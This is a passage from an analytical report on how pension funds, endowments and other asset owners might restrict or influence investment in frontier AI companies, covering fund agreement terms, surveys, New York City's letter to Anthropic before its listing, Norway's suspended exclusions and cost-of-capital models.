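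Kastiel and Nili studied what happens after investors sign, using 153 lawsuits filed over 40 years against 100 private equity firms, the 50 largest and 50 smallest on an industry list of 300. Investors brought only six of the lawsuits, and institutions such as pension funds brought only three. The search would have missed disputes that ended in private. The firms were mainly buyout firms, but Kastiel and Nili cite an earlier study of 245 lawsuits against venture capital firms, of which limited partners brought 8.6 percent.

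The 62 agreements help explain why so few investors sue.

| Term | Share of the 62 agreements |
|---|---|
| Protects the general partner from most liability and lets the fund cover its costs | 100% |
| Sends every dispute to arbitration | 18% |
| Lets partners remove the general partner without giving a reason | 19% |
| Lets partners remove it only for a material breach | 27% |
| Lets partners remove it only after a court finds that it committed certain crimes | 19% |

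On these figures, fewer than half of the funds would match the ILPA model by letting limited partners remove a general partner for breaking an AI covenant. None of the agreements signed before April 2008 explicitly waived the general partner's fiduciary duties, but 92 percent of the later ones did. Limited partners in those later funds cannot rely on these duties, so they need any AI limit in writing.

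Kastiel and Nili also interviewed 20 people, mainly investment officers at limited partners and lawyers who advise either side. Most said the main reason limited partners don't sue a manager is that they may lose their place in the manager's next fund. The two sides usually settle in private, and the manager sometimes offers a lower fee or the chance to co-invest later.

The shortage of lawsuits is poor evidence that managers keep their promises, because breaches can be settled privately. For example, a general partner might use a foundation's money to buy OpenAI shares despite the foundation's right to be excused from the investment, then offer it a discount on the partner's next fund. If the foundation accepts, nobody outside learns of the breach, and OpenAI keeps any money it received.

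Limited partners can also report a manager anonymously to the American securities regulator. Kastiel and Nili found 74 enforcement actions against private equity firms and their affiliates, 58 of which involved inadequate disclosure. A report would be most useful if a manager told investors that it avoided frontier AI companies and then bought one.

### Bargaining with an oversubscribed manager

Fundraising in early 2026 resembled the years of plentiful capital in Gompers and Lerner's study, at least for the most sought-after managers. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that five firms raised 73.1 percent of the money that investors committed to American venture capital funds in the first quarter. The next ten raised 15.4 percent, and all the others raised 11.5 percent. One quarter can be unusual, because a few very large funds may close at the same time, but firms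 that raise this much have little reason to change their terms for one pension fund.

The companies had plenty of money on offer too. PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026) estimates that in the same quarter, investors had $1 available for every $0.90 that AI startups sought at the venture-growth stage, when companies are older and need larger sums. If investors with a tenth of that money had withdrawn, the rest would still have covered the demand. Outside AI, late-stage startups received $1 for every $2.80 they sought, so they would have found a lost investor much harder to replace. These figures are totals for whole groups of companies, and a single company that wants tens of billions of dollars can still struggle to fill a round.

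High returns make limited partners reluctant to risk their access to good managers. Pandian and Dunbar, who work at PRI, heard anecdotally that some limited partners are afraid to raise social and environmental issues with venture capital managers. They cite an index of 2,233 American venture capital funds that returned 32 percent, presumably a year, over the 25 years to March 2022, compared with 12 percent for the Nasdaq Composite. That average includes a few funds with exceptionally high returns, and investors most fear losing access to those funds.

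The survey evidence on bargaining power is mixed. In ILPA surveys between 2020 and 2022, which Kastiel and Nili cite, only 8 percent of limited partners said they managed to improve terms. Many accepted poor terms because they feared losing their allocation. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation disputed ILPA's claim that a few managers dominate private equity, and criticised its survey questions as vague. In a later survey by ILPA (2026), 49 percent of limited partners reported "somewhat" more negotiating leverage than a year earlier. But that survey covered private equity in general, so a pension fund may have gained leverage with an ordinary buyout manager but not with a popular AI investor.

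A limited partner that wants an AI restriction from a popular manager should therefore first ask for an excuse right, because a fund-wide ban could drive away the investors who came for AI. But an excuse right seldom reduces an AI company's funding. A new manager looking for its first large investor might accept a ban, but it may also be less likely to get into a frontier AI company's funding round.

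PitchBook notes that AI companies choose investors who offer more than money, which gives managers a reason to bring in credible limited partners. A well-known endowment's name could help a manager win a place in a funding round, so the endowment might ask for conditions in return. However, a company that can choose its investors may prefer one that sets no conditions.

An investor is in a weaker position when it negotiates alone. One of Kastiel and Nili's interviewees said that a manager might reply, "you're the only investor raising this as an issue". A limited partner can't easily check this because it has little contact with the fund's other investors. A pension fund that knows two other investors want the same excuse right can at least challenge that reply.

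### What limited partners say about AI

VentureESG, a network for responsible investment in venture capital, interviewed 26 of the largest institutional limited partners in venture capital. Two of its staff reported the results in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* (2025). Three in four of the institutions saw significant long-term investment risk in the harm data and AI technology can do to others. Only 19 percent thought they had enough expertise to develop their own approach to responsible investment in data and AI, compared with 75 percent for environmental, social and governance issues in general.

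VentureESG ran the project with the Project Liberty Institute, which promotes what it calls a fair data economy. In *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, Fehlinger (2025) announced the institute's white paper on the findings, *Pushing Forward*. He reported that 88 percent of respondents wanted evidence-based questions about data and AI to put to venture capital managers.

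The percentages probably come from fewer than 26 institutions. Nineteen out of 26 is 73 percent and 20 out of 26 is 77 percent, so 26 respondents can't produce 75 percent. If the same number answered each question, the only group size up to 26 that gives 19, 75 and 88 percent is 16. In that case, "three in four" means 12 institutions, and only three felt they had enough expertise.

The respondents were also not a random sample, because they had agreed to take part in a project on responsible investment and so were probably more concerned than other limited partners. According to Fehlinger, the harms they had in mind included damage to mental health, political polarisation and people's loss of control over their data. An investor could worry about all three without having considered whether a developer might lose control of a model.

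The lack of expertise is more revealing, because these institutions had more reason than most to study the subject. One European state investor said, "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like". An investor in that position can't easily write a covenant that separates acceptable AI companies from unacceptable ones. VentureESG's staff also found that limited partners tended to rely on their managers' knowledge, though they recognised that they could not properly evaluate those managers.

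Another survey suggests that many managers also lack the expertise. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Reframe Venture, run by VentureESG's co-founder Johannes Lenhard, surveyed 56 venture capital investors with the Project Liberty Institute and another partner. The researchers also interviewed 30 managers and limited partners. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73 percent of those surveyed believed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But according to UK Private Capital (2026), only 14 percent rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing.

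A manager that can't assess AI risk would struggle to apply a covenant that requires judgment, such as a ban on companies with inadequate safety testing, but could apply a list of named companies. The organisations behind the survey have an interest in finding a gap in managers' ability to assess AI risk, because they promote responsible AI and released a toolkit for such assessments in December 2025.

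The project's organisers often cite the total assets of the investors they reach. Project Liberty Institute's *PLI and Partners Convene $4.4T to Drive Responsible Investment* describes a meeting of mainly North American institutions with more than $4.4 trillion. By March 2026, the effort had reached over 80 limited partners with more than $6 trillion. The published results do not show how much of that money, if any, is subject to an AI restriction.

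### Pension funds linked to military AI

Empower, working with the Business and Human Rights Centre, Open MIC and the Heartland Initiative, tried to trace pension money to AI developers without seeing the contracts. The Centre's report, *Saving for the future or threatening the future* (2026), links at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, to 32 companies whose generative AI has current or potential military uses.

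For the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?*, researchers searched company websites, press releases and news reports for companies that had developed, sold or promoted generative AI for military or national security use. They then used Preqin, a commercial database of private investments, to count the funding rounds in which each investor had probably taken part. The pension funds invest indirectly, as limited partners of the private equity and venture capital firms that invest in these companies. The paper does not explain how the researchers matched pension funds to those firms.

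Whether researchers match pension funds to venture capital firms or to individual funds matters because a firm usually runs several funds. If a teachers' pension scheme joined a firm's 2015 fund, and the firm's 2023 fund bought shares in Anthropic, the scheme would have a link to the firm but no money in Anthropic. Researchers who matched pension funds to firms would count the scheme as an investor in Anthropic, while those who matched them to individual funds would not.

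Even a correct match doesn't show how much an investor put into a company. If a pension fund supplied 5 percent of a $1 billion fund, and that fund put $20 million into Anthropic, the pension fund's share of the investment would be $1 million. Another pension fund's share might be $100 million, but each would add one to the total. The total also doesn't show whether a limited partner used an excuse right or whether the manager has since sold the shares. Transamerica, one of the investors the researchers contacted, replied that it had sold its corporate venture portfolio in 2021.

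Only some of the 32 companies develop frontier AI. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but also the software company Palantir and insoundz, which makes audio technology. Thinking Machines Lab qualified because a senior adviser joined the US Army Reserve. The researchers concentrated on private companies, so the list leaves out Google and Meta. A pension fund could therefore be one of the 182 without owning any part of a frontier AI company, while another with millions of dollars in Alphabet shares might not appear. The Equable Institute's *The Many Ways AI Will Reshape Pensions* describes other routes to investment that a search of private funding rounds would miss, including shares held through outside managers and index funds. Equable's separate count of at least 18 American public pension funds with private stakes in Anthropic is narrower, but better evidence about a single frontier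 AI company.

Even with these gaps, the briefing suggests that many pension funds already have contracts with managers who finance AI developers. The pension funds could use these relationships to reach the companies, starting by asking for different terms in the managers' next funds.

### The contract terms the briefing recommends

The briefing's most achievable recommendation is for general partners to report regularly on possible military uses of the AI they finance and on its effects on human rights. They would also consider human rights and humanitarian law when they value, choose and monitor companies. A manager could agree to this without giving up a deal, and few seem to do it already. The Business and Human Rights Centre surveyed ten of the largest venture capital funds active in generative AI and two startup accelerators, and only one of the 12 said it checked for human rights issues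 before investing.

A stricter proposal would make pension money conditional on safeguards that keep civilian data separate from military data. A venture capital fund with a small stake in OpenAI can't impose such safeguards, but its general partner could promise to invest only in companies that already have them.

The briefing also calls on pension funds to exclude high-risk generative AI that "may reasonably cause, contribute to or facilitate" violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A general partner would find this hard to apply before a bid, because someone could use almost any general-purpose model to help commit a violation. A ban on companies that supply AI for selecting military targets would be narrower and easier to check. Neither exclusion would much help an owner mainly worried that a developer might lose control of its models, since a company with no military customers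 could still take that risk.

Some limited partners worry that asking for these terms would overstep their role. The briefing replies that managing risk is not the same as controlling a fund, which fits the Delaware safe harbours. Some also fear losing access to a good manager. The briefing argues that a manager's refusal to accept safeguards is a warning sign, and that market norms will shift if several investors ask for them. It also claims, without giving figures, that damage to a pension fund's reputation costs far more than losing access to one manager. However, missing one successful AI investment can be very expensive.

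### What university endowments have disclosed

Observer reported in 2026 that the University of Michigan had invested $20 million in OpenAI when it was still a research nonprofit, and that the stake was now worth an estimated $2 billion. If Michigan had refused on ethical grounds to invest and kept the money in cash, it would have missed a gain of about $1.98 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the usual cost of an AI exclusion, because news reports tend to feature the early investments that succeeded. A university that made ten such investments might have lost money on most of them. The $2 billion valuation is also uncertain because the shares don't trade on an exchange.

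Harvard has disclosed a $2.2 billion stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI. The stake is almost 4 percent of Harvard's $57 billion endowment, a large holding for a diversified investor. However, AI is only part of SpaceX's business.

Other endowments invest in AI developers through fund managers. Observer reports that Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, which both invested in OpenAI, rely heavily on money from endowments such as those of Michigan, Yale and Princeton. It gives no amounts for individual universities, so these links have the same weakness as those in the pension briefing.

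Stakes become easier to see once a company lists, because large investment managers must report their American-listed shares to the securities regulator every quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic, for the end of December 2026, are due in February 2027. An endowment that manages its own shares may appear in them by name, but a pension fund that owns Anthropic through an index fund will not, because the index fund's manager files the report.

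## What asset owners and fund managers have done so far

No asset owner is publicly known to have used a contract to stop a fund from investing in a frontier AI company. Owners have instead written to the companies or sold shares in businesses that supply AI to armies and police, and some fund managers have signed voluntary pledges. Norway's parliament suspended the sovereign fund's ethical rules when they might have forced the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

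### New York City's letter to Anthropic

In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing. Levine, the city's elected financial officer, oversees five pension funds, which held $330 billion at the end of August and serve more than 750,000 people. He wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 14 October, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, and the letter became public the next day.

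Levine based his argument largely on Anthropic's own statements. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the company reportedly warned in its prospectus that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, according to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*. Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to "the timing of an IPO". He wanted Anthropic to pause until it had dealt with its own concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. In the passages news agencies quoted, he didn't say how to judge whether it had done so.

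Levine also had a financial reason for asking Anthropic to pause its IPO. He warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could severely damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). This fits his statement, in an interview republished in Pension Policy International's *US. Mark Levine’s Priorities at the NYC Pension System*, that his first obligation was to protect members' retirement assets.

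When he wrote, the city's funds had a combined exposure to Anthropic of about $7 million, held through private equity, CNA reported. That is roughly 0.002 percent of their assets. The listing would make them buy more without any trustee choosing the company, because they track the Russell 3000 index. If they have $40 billion in accounts that follow the index, and Anthropic starts at 0.2 percent of it, as estimated earlier for the Russell 1000, they would own about $80 million of Anthropic shares, more than eleven times their private exposure.

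#### Why he could only ask

Levine had no contract he could use to stop the listing. An excuse right would only have kept the pension funds' own money out, and even a fund-wide ban would have bound the general partner, not Anthropic. An investor that buys shares directly from a company can negotiate a say over when the company lists, but New York held its stake indirectly.

The pension boards could have excluded Anthropic from their index accounts, as three of them did with fossil fuel companies. Levine could not order this himself. Each fund's board has to approve its investment decisions, while the comptroller's office makes recommendations, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Can Zohran Mamdani divest NYC from Israel?* (2025). The boards typically include the comptroller, one person appointed by the mayor and several union representatives. A letter was quick and needed no vote.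 An exclusion also would not have delayed the listing, since other investors wanted the shares.

#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. On 16 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relayed a social media post saying that the company had opened communication with Levine. 金融界 reported that Levine also said the two sides had been in contact. Neither report describes any promise by Anthropic.

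On 15 October, the day the letter became public, Anthropic announced that it would give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the same access as employees to assess its models' risks. Amodei had already committed the company to outside evaluators in September, so the announcement was probably not a response to the letter.

Levine repeated his warning in early November, with more emphasis on shareholders' rights. Anthropic's prospectus stated that the company might slow or stop development if the risks exceeded its safeguards, Al Bayan reported, but public shareholders could not make it do so. The seven founders control a majority of the vote and decide how to use it with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. New York's hypothetical $80 million of shares would carry about 0.003 percent of the vote.

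Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. It priced the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced on 10 November, according to The Tech Portal. The shares began trading 36 days after the date of Levine's letter.

That day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. He also said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Levine and Amodei may therefore want much the same thing, but Amodei's statement leaves the decision with Anthropic and gives pension funds no way to enforce his promise.

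New York's index accounts are due to buy Anthropic shares when the company joins the Russell indices in December. The research firm Intropic, cited by Business Standard, estimates that index funds of all kinds could buy the equivalent of 29 percent of the shares sold in the offering. An owner that opposes a listing can therefore end up buying the shares afterwards and helping to support their price, unless it changes its index instructions in time.

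#### Would a larger group have done better?

Earlier, in May 2026, Levine had written with New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, and the chief executive of the California Public Employees' Retirement System, Marcie Frost, to object to SpaceX's reported plans for its own listing. Their institutions together managed more than $1 trillion. They warned that the structure would favour management more than any previously brought to American public markets at that scale, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). SpaceX listed in June.

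The two letters are only partly comparable, because the investors who wrote to SpaceX objected to its governance and did not ask it to stop developing anything. But neither company depended on the people who wrote to it. A threat to stay out of both offerings would have been more serious, although it would have required board votes and raised antitrust questions about joint refusals.

A pension fund that owns listed shares can also put proposals to other shareholders. SOC Investment Group, which works with pension funds sponsored by American unions, has used such proposals to raise AI issues. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, so directors can ignore them even if they pass, whereas a fund manager is bound by any exclusion in a mandate it has signed.

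### Norway suspends its exclusions

Norway's sovereign fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, can exclude companies from its portfolio, which is a much stronger tool than a letter. The fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue and is worth about $2 trillion, including roughly $1.4 trillion in shares. Its ethical guidelines allow it to exclude a company for certain products, such as tobacco, or for contributing to serious wrongs, such as human rights violations. An independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends exclusions. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund and makes the final decision. Once it excludes a company, its staff must sell the shares and cannot buy them back until the bank lifts the exclusion.

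In August 2025, Norges Bank excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar because Israeli authorities had used its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. It also excluded five Israeli banks. The American government objected to the Caterpillar decision, and politicians in Norway began to ask which companies might be next. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud computing to Israeli public bodies, so the reasoning used to exclude Caterpillar might apply to them too.

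Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the fund could be forced to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies and would then no longer be a broad index investor. On 4 November 2025, parliament voted to suspend new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the guidelines. Existing exclusions stayed in force, and Norges Bank could still question companies and vote the fund's shares. The review was expected to take about a year.

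The sums involved help explain why parliament acted before the council had recommended selling any of the three. If Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make up about 16 percent of the S&P 500, and American shares make up 64 percent of a global index, the four are about 10 percent of the global index. To drop them, a fund with $1.4 trillion in shares would have to sell roughly $140 billion. In a year when the four returned 20 percentage points more than the rest of the index, the fund would then trail the index by about $28 billion.

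An AI safety rule would raise the same problem Norway faced because it could cover the same companies, even though Norway was not considering whether their models might escape control. A conduct rule seems easy to keep when it excludes a machinery maker, but the people who wrote it have a strong reason to change it when it would exclude a tenth of the index. An owner that wants its rule to last would do better to decide how to treat very large companies before one of them breaks the rule. It could, for example, require years of engagement before any sale.

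### Palantir: sell or stay and ask

Palantir is a much smaller part of the market, so investors can exclude it at less risk. The company makes data analysis software for armies, police forces and businesses. It mostly builds its products around models from other developers, so it isn't a frontier AI company.

Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, disclosed in October 2024 that it had sold its Palantir shares, worth about $24 million. It was concerned that Palantir's work for Israel could make Storebrand complicit in violations of humanitarian law and human rights. It cited software that could help the authorities monitor Palestinians in the occupied territories. Storebrand had asked Palantir about this and said it received no reply. The exclusion bound Storebrand's portfolio managers but placed no obligation on Palantir.

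The exclusion also proved expensive relative to the size of the holding. Palantir's shares roughly quadrupled between the announcement and the end of 2025, so Storebrand's clients missed a gain of around $70 million, which was less than 0.1 percent of the more than $100 billion the firm managed. If Storebrand's aim was to avoid taking part in Palantir's work, the exclusion achieved it.

New York City chose to keep its Palantir shares, and in February 2026 Comptroller Mark Levine asked the company to commission an independent human rights inquiry into its contract with the Department of Homeland Security and the department's immigration enforcement agency. The city's five pension funds had $457 million in Palantir, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), about 65 times their later reported exposure to Anthropic. Levine cited the contract's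 reputational, legal and financial risks, which made the request easier to defend as protecting members' money than a purely ethical objection would have been.

Because New York kept its shares, it could still vote and ask questions. Those rights are limited at Palantir too, where the founders' special class of shares gives them close to half the vote. Storebrand got a definite result because it could sell without anyone's permission, while New York would get one only if Palantir agreed to an inquiry.

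Both investors objected to how particular customers used a product, so their reasons would be little help in a covenant about loss of control. The same is true of the military exclusions proposed to pension funds. A covenant that covered every supplier to Israel or to American immigration authorities would probably also cover Microsoft and Amazon, which is the problem Norway ran into.

### Promises by fund managers

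Private fund managers have mostly accepted restrictions that they wrote themselves. In November 2023, the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published responsible AI commitments, which about 35 venture capital firms signed. The firms promised to make reasonable efforts to encourage their portfolio companies to test their systems, forecast risks and be open about how the technology works. The commitments are voluntary, and a firm that invests in a developer that does no safety testing does not break a contract with its limited partners.

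Paladin Capital Group, an American cybersecurity investor, led a narrower set of voluntary commitments in March 2024. The investors who joined it promised to help prevent the spread and misuse of commercial spyware, software that governments buy to break into people's phones. The American government welcomed the commitments as part of a wider campaign against spyware.

Even this more specific promise was open to interpretation. Paladin had earlier invested in Boldend, an American company that developed hacking tools. Whether that investment was inconsistent with the commitments depends on how an investor defines misuse and which governments it trusts. A promise not to finance "irresponsible" AI would be even harder to apply, since investors would have to agree on what makes a model irresponsible. A limited partner could make either promise enforceable by putting it in a side letter, but it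 would need to replace the general terms with specific criteria for what counts as a breach.

#### The European Investment Fund

The European Investment Fund (EIF) has gone further by turning a published list of restrictions into contract terms. The EIF is a public institution that invests in many European venture capital funds as a limited partner. Its guidelines on restricted sectors bar those funds from financing activities such as tobacco production and casinos. A manager that wants the EIF's money has to accept the restrictions for the whole fund, so they also limit how other investors' money is used.

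The guidelines' section on information technology covers research and products that are specifically aimed at supporting online gambling, pornography or a restricted sector, or that are intended to let people illegally enter computer networks or download data. It would cover an AI tool sold to criminals for breaking into companies' networks, but not a general-purpose model that some users could turn to that purpose, because the test depends on what the developer intends.

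Another clause bars activities that are illegal where they take place. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rank people by their behaviour and treat them worse as a result. The EIF's restrictions would therefore also cover a European start-up that sold such a system. Training a very large model is legal in the EU if the developer meets its obligations, so a fund with EIF money could still invest in a frontier AI company that met them.

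The most useful precedent is the EIF's section on biology, which requires managers to give specific assurances that the legal, regulatory and ethical issues are under control when they support research on human cloning or genetically modified organisms, rather than prohibiting that support outright. The EIF could use the same wording for companies that train models above a certain size, and require evidence of safety testing before the fund invests. Managers already accept this kind of clause as a condition of public money, so they would not have to learn a new procedure, although someone would still have to judge the evidence.

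### When OpenAI restricted its investors

OpenAI tried to restrict its own investors when it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024. The Financial Times reported that the company had asked investors in the round not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI had been offered more money than it needed, so it could ask for terms that an ordinary start-up would not get.

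Accounts differ on how far the request bound investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later denied under oath that the company had imposed a general ban. He said that investors who continued to receive its confidential information had been told they would lose access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors, meaning those that brought influence or inside knowledge. On his account, investors could still back Anthropic, though doing so might end their access.

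Some of OpenAI's investors put money into rivals anyway. Fidelity, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX all took part in OpenAI's October round, and all three appeared among xAI's investors that December. Microsoft and Nvidia later bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. These investments suggest that even a highly sought-after company could not stop large investors from backing its rivals, but they do not prove that anyone broke a promise, since the investors may have had exemptions or counted as passive.

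Elon Musk, who owns much of xAI through SpaceX, challenged the practice as part of a wider lawsuit against OpenAI. In March 2025, a federal judge refused his request for a preliminary order against the company, without deciding whether such a restriction could break antitrust law. OpenAI's reasons for the restriction were commercial, as was Musk's interest in opposing it, so the dispute was not about AI safety.

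The penalty Altman described could be useful to asset owners. OpenAI could stop sending information without having to sue anyone or prove a loss. A pension fund could similarly tell a general partner that it will consider investing in the firm's next fund only if the firm reports every investment in a frontier AI company and the safety checks it made. The most popular AI investors could still refuse without much harm to themselves.

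### How long restrictions last

A restriction on AI investments would need to last through changes of leadership and years of high returns. Fossil fuel restrictions have already faced similar tests. In 2022, Princeton University decided to cut ties with 90 companies involved in coal for power stations or oil from tar sands, and its endowment managers said they would also eliminate holdings in listed fossil fuel companies. The university reversed course on oil and gas in 2026. Because it had imposed the restriction on itself, it could remove it without anyone else's consent, and the students and staff who had won the original decision had no contract to enforce.

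In New York, the obstacle was getting a restriction adopted. On 26 November 2025, Levine's predecessor, Brad Lander, recommended that the city's pension funds stop using BlackRock because its approach to climate change fell short of his standards. BlackRock managed about $42 billion in American index shares for three of the funds. A client can leave its manager at short notice under an ordinary mandate, so the contracts were not a serious barrier.

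The same day, Kathryn Wylde, head of the business group Partnership for New York City, called the recommendation "unilateral and incomprehensible" and said she hoped pragmatic interests would prevail once Levine took office (Wylde 2025, *Statement from Kathryn Wylde*). BlackRock is a member of her group, which gave her a reason to defend the company. Opponents blocked the proposal. Lander had made it about five weeks before his term ended, which left him little time to win over the boards.

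Even if the boards had agreed, the funds could have kept owning the same companies through another index manager. The change would have affected who spoke to the companies and voted the shares. Likewise, an owner that dismissed BlackRock over AI safety would still hold Alphabet unless it also changed the index.

Lander had more success with the city's Israel bonds, which he only had to let mature. When $39 million of them came due in 2023, he did not reinvest the money. Levine said before his election that he intended to buy the bonds again, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. A successor could just as easily reverse an AI policy that depends on one official's judgment.

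A fund agreement offers more protection because the ILPA terms set a 90 percent threshold for changing it. A new comptroller who wanted the fund to buy OpenAI shares could not change the agreement alone, and would usually have to wait until the next fund to negotiate different terms.

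## Whether exclusions change what companies can raise or do

An exclusion can last for decades without costing the company anything, because other investors may supply the money on the same terms. Economists have modelled when this happens and tested it on companies that investors shunned over apartheid, tobacco and coal. Most find that excluding listed shares has little effect unless a very large part of the market joins in. The best evidence that refusing money changed what companies did comes from banks that stopped lending to coal companies. No known study has measured the effect on a frontier AI company.

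### Why the remaining investors ask for more

A company's cost of capital is the return investors require to put money into it. If some investors exclude the company, the others have to own more of it. Their portfolios then depend more on that one company's performance, so they require a higher return.

Suppose the company makes up a fraction *x* of the stock market, and investors with a fraction *λ* of all wealth exclude it. Before the exclusion, everyone had *x* of their portfolio in the company. Afterwards, the remaining investors need to have *x* ÷ (1 − *λ*) in it, an increase of:

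*x* ÷ (1 − *λ*) − *x* = *xλ* ÷ (1 − *λ*)

How much they charge for this depends on σ², the variance of the part of the company's return that is unrelated to the market, and on γ, which measures how strongly investors dislike variance. In the standard model of portfolio choice, each unit of extra weight in the company adds γσ² to the return they require. The part of the return that moves with the market drops out, because the excluding investors buy other shares from the remaining ones and take on about as much market risk as they gave up. The cost of capital therefore rises by approximately:

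γσ² × *xλ* ÷ (1 − *λ*)

Take γ = 3, a standard deviation σ of 30 percent a year, and a company that makes up 5 percent of the market. If investors with 10 percent of all wealth exclude it, the rise is 3 × 0.09 × 0.05 × 0.111, or 0.15 percentage points. The last column of the table applies the rise to a $10 billion data centre that previously had to earn $1 billion a year.

| Wealth that excludes the company | Company's weight in the remaining portfolios | Rise in cost of capital | Extra yearly profit the data centre needs |
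|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% | 0.03 points | $3 million |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.15 points | $15 million |
| 20% | 6.3% | 0.34 points | $34 million |
| 50% | 10% | 1.35 points | $135 million |
| 80% | 25% | 5.4 points | $540 million |

The formula assumes that all investors have the same forecasts and the same dislike of risk, care only about average return and variance, and can buy more of the company whenever the price suits them. It also assumes that the excluding investors move their money into other shares, and that the company's market weight, *x*, stays the same. Large exclusions would reduce *x* by lowering the share price, so the bottom rows are only rough.

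Index funds violate another of the formula's assumptions, because they hold each company at its market weight and don't buy extra when it gets cheaper. If index investors own a fraction *p* of all wealth, the last part of the formula becomes *xλ* ÷ (1 − *λ* − *p*). With half of all wealth in index funds, an exclusion by 10 percent of investors would raise the cost of capital by 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.15, because active investors with only 40 percent of the wealth would have to absorb the shares.

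### What the published models predict

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) used this mechanism in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* to work out when a polluting company would clean up. In their model, a company that reforms wins back the green investors who shunned it, so it reforms if being shunned raises its cost of capital by more than the cost of cleaning up. With realistic numbers, no company reforms unless green investors control more than 20 percent of all funds. Evidence at the time suggested that they controlled 10 percent at most.

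The same reasoning shows which demands investors might win with an AI exclusion. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion earns a constant profit and investors require a return of 10 percent. If an exclusion raised that return by 0.15 percentage points, the company's value would fall by about 1.5 percent, or $15 billion. Managers who want a high share price would accept a $5 billion programme of safety testing if it ended the exclusion, but they wouldn't cancel a model worth $30 billion. They would also need to know exactly what would bring the investors back, and they can't learn that from a permanent ban on all frontier AI companies.

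Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are more sceptical. Their formula has the same form as the one above, but they apply it to a broad group of companies that a social index leaves out. These companies make up 27 percent of the American market by value, and their returns have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the companies in the index. About 2 percent of mutual fund money is in funds that invest on environmental, social and governance grounds. With a market return 6 points above the safe rate, as Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) show in slides on the paper, the difference in the cost of capital is:

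6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.004 percentage points

Even if 33 percent of investors excluded these companies, the highest estimate from the industry's own trade groups, the effect would be only about 0.1 points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

The high correlation explains much of this result. A large portfolio of shunned companies performs so much like the rest of the market that other investors need only a slightly higher return to hold more of it. A single AI developer has fewer close substitutes. Suppose Anthropic grows to 1.6 percent of the market as more of its shares become tradable, and the part of its return unrelated to the rest of the market has a standard deviation of 60 percent, as assumed earlier. An exclusion by 2 percent of investors would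 then raise its cost of capital by about 0.035 percentage points. That is eight times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure but adds only $3.5 million a year to what a $10 billion data centre must earn.

Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their prediction on companies that joined or left the social index between 2002 and 2021. Share prices rose by 0.24 percent when companies joined, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the largest fund tracking the index held only about $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth $50 trillion, so little money moved when a company's status changed. The test is better evidence about exclusions on that scale than about an exclusion adopted by many of the world's largest pension funds.

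#### Selling or voting

*Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2021) compares selling a company's shares with voting to change what it does, and finds that voting needs far less goodwill from investors.

Suppose a safer version of a model would cost an AI company $20 billion and spare the public $100 billion of harm, for a net benefit to society of $80 billion. An investor who owns one ten-millionth of the company would bear $2,000 of the cost. If she values a dollar of benefit to others at one millionth of a dollar of her own, the net benefit is worth $80,000 to her, so she votes for the safer version. If most shareholders care even this little and the vote is binding, the company adopts the safer version.

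Selling requires her to care much more about strangers. She can only lower the share price and hope that the managers respond, while investors who care nothing about the harm buy some of what she sells. In the model, nobody sells unless the most public-spirited investor values the avoided harm at three quarters or more of what avoiding it costs the company. Here she would have to value $100 billion of avoided harm at $15 billion or more, which means valuing a stranger's dollar at 15 cents or more. Selling can also push companies into changes that cost society more than they save.

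If most investors are purely selfish, a vote fails and selling is more effective than voting. Selling is also more effective where founders hold a majority of the votes, as they do at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, because other shareholders cannot win. The argument for voting therefore applies better to Microsoft and Amazon, although most American shareholder proposals are only advisory.

### What happened to shares that investors avoided

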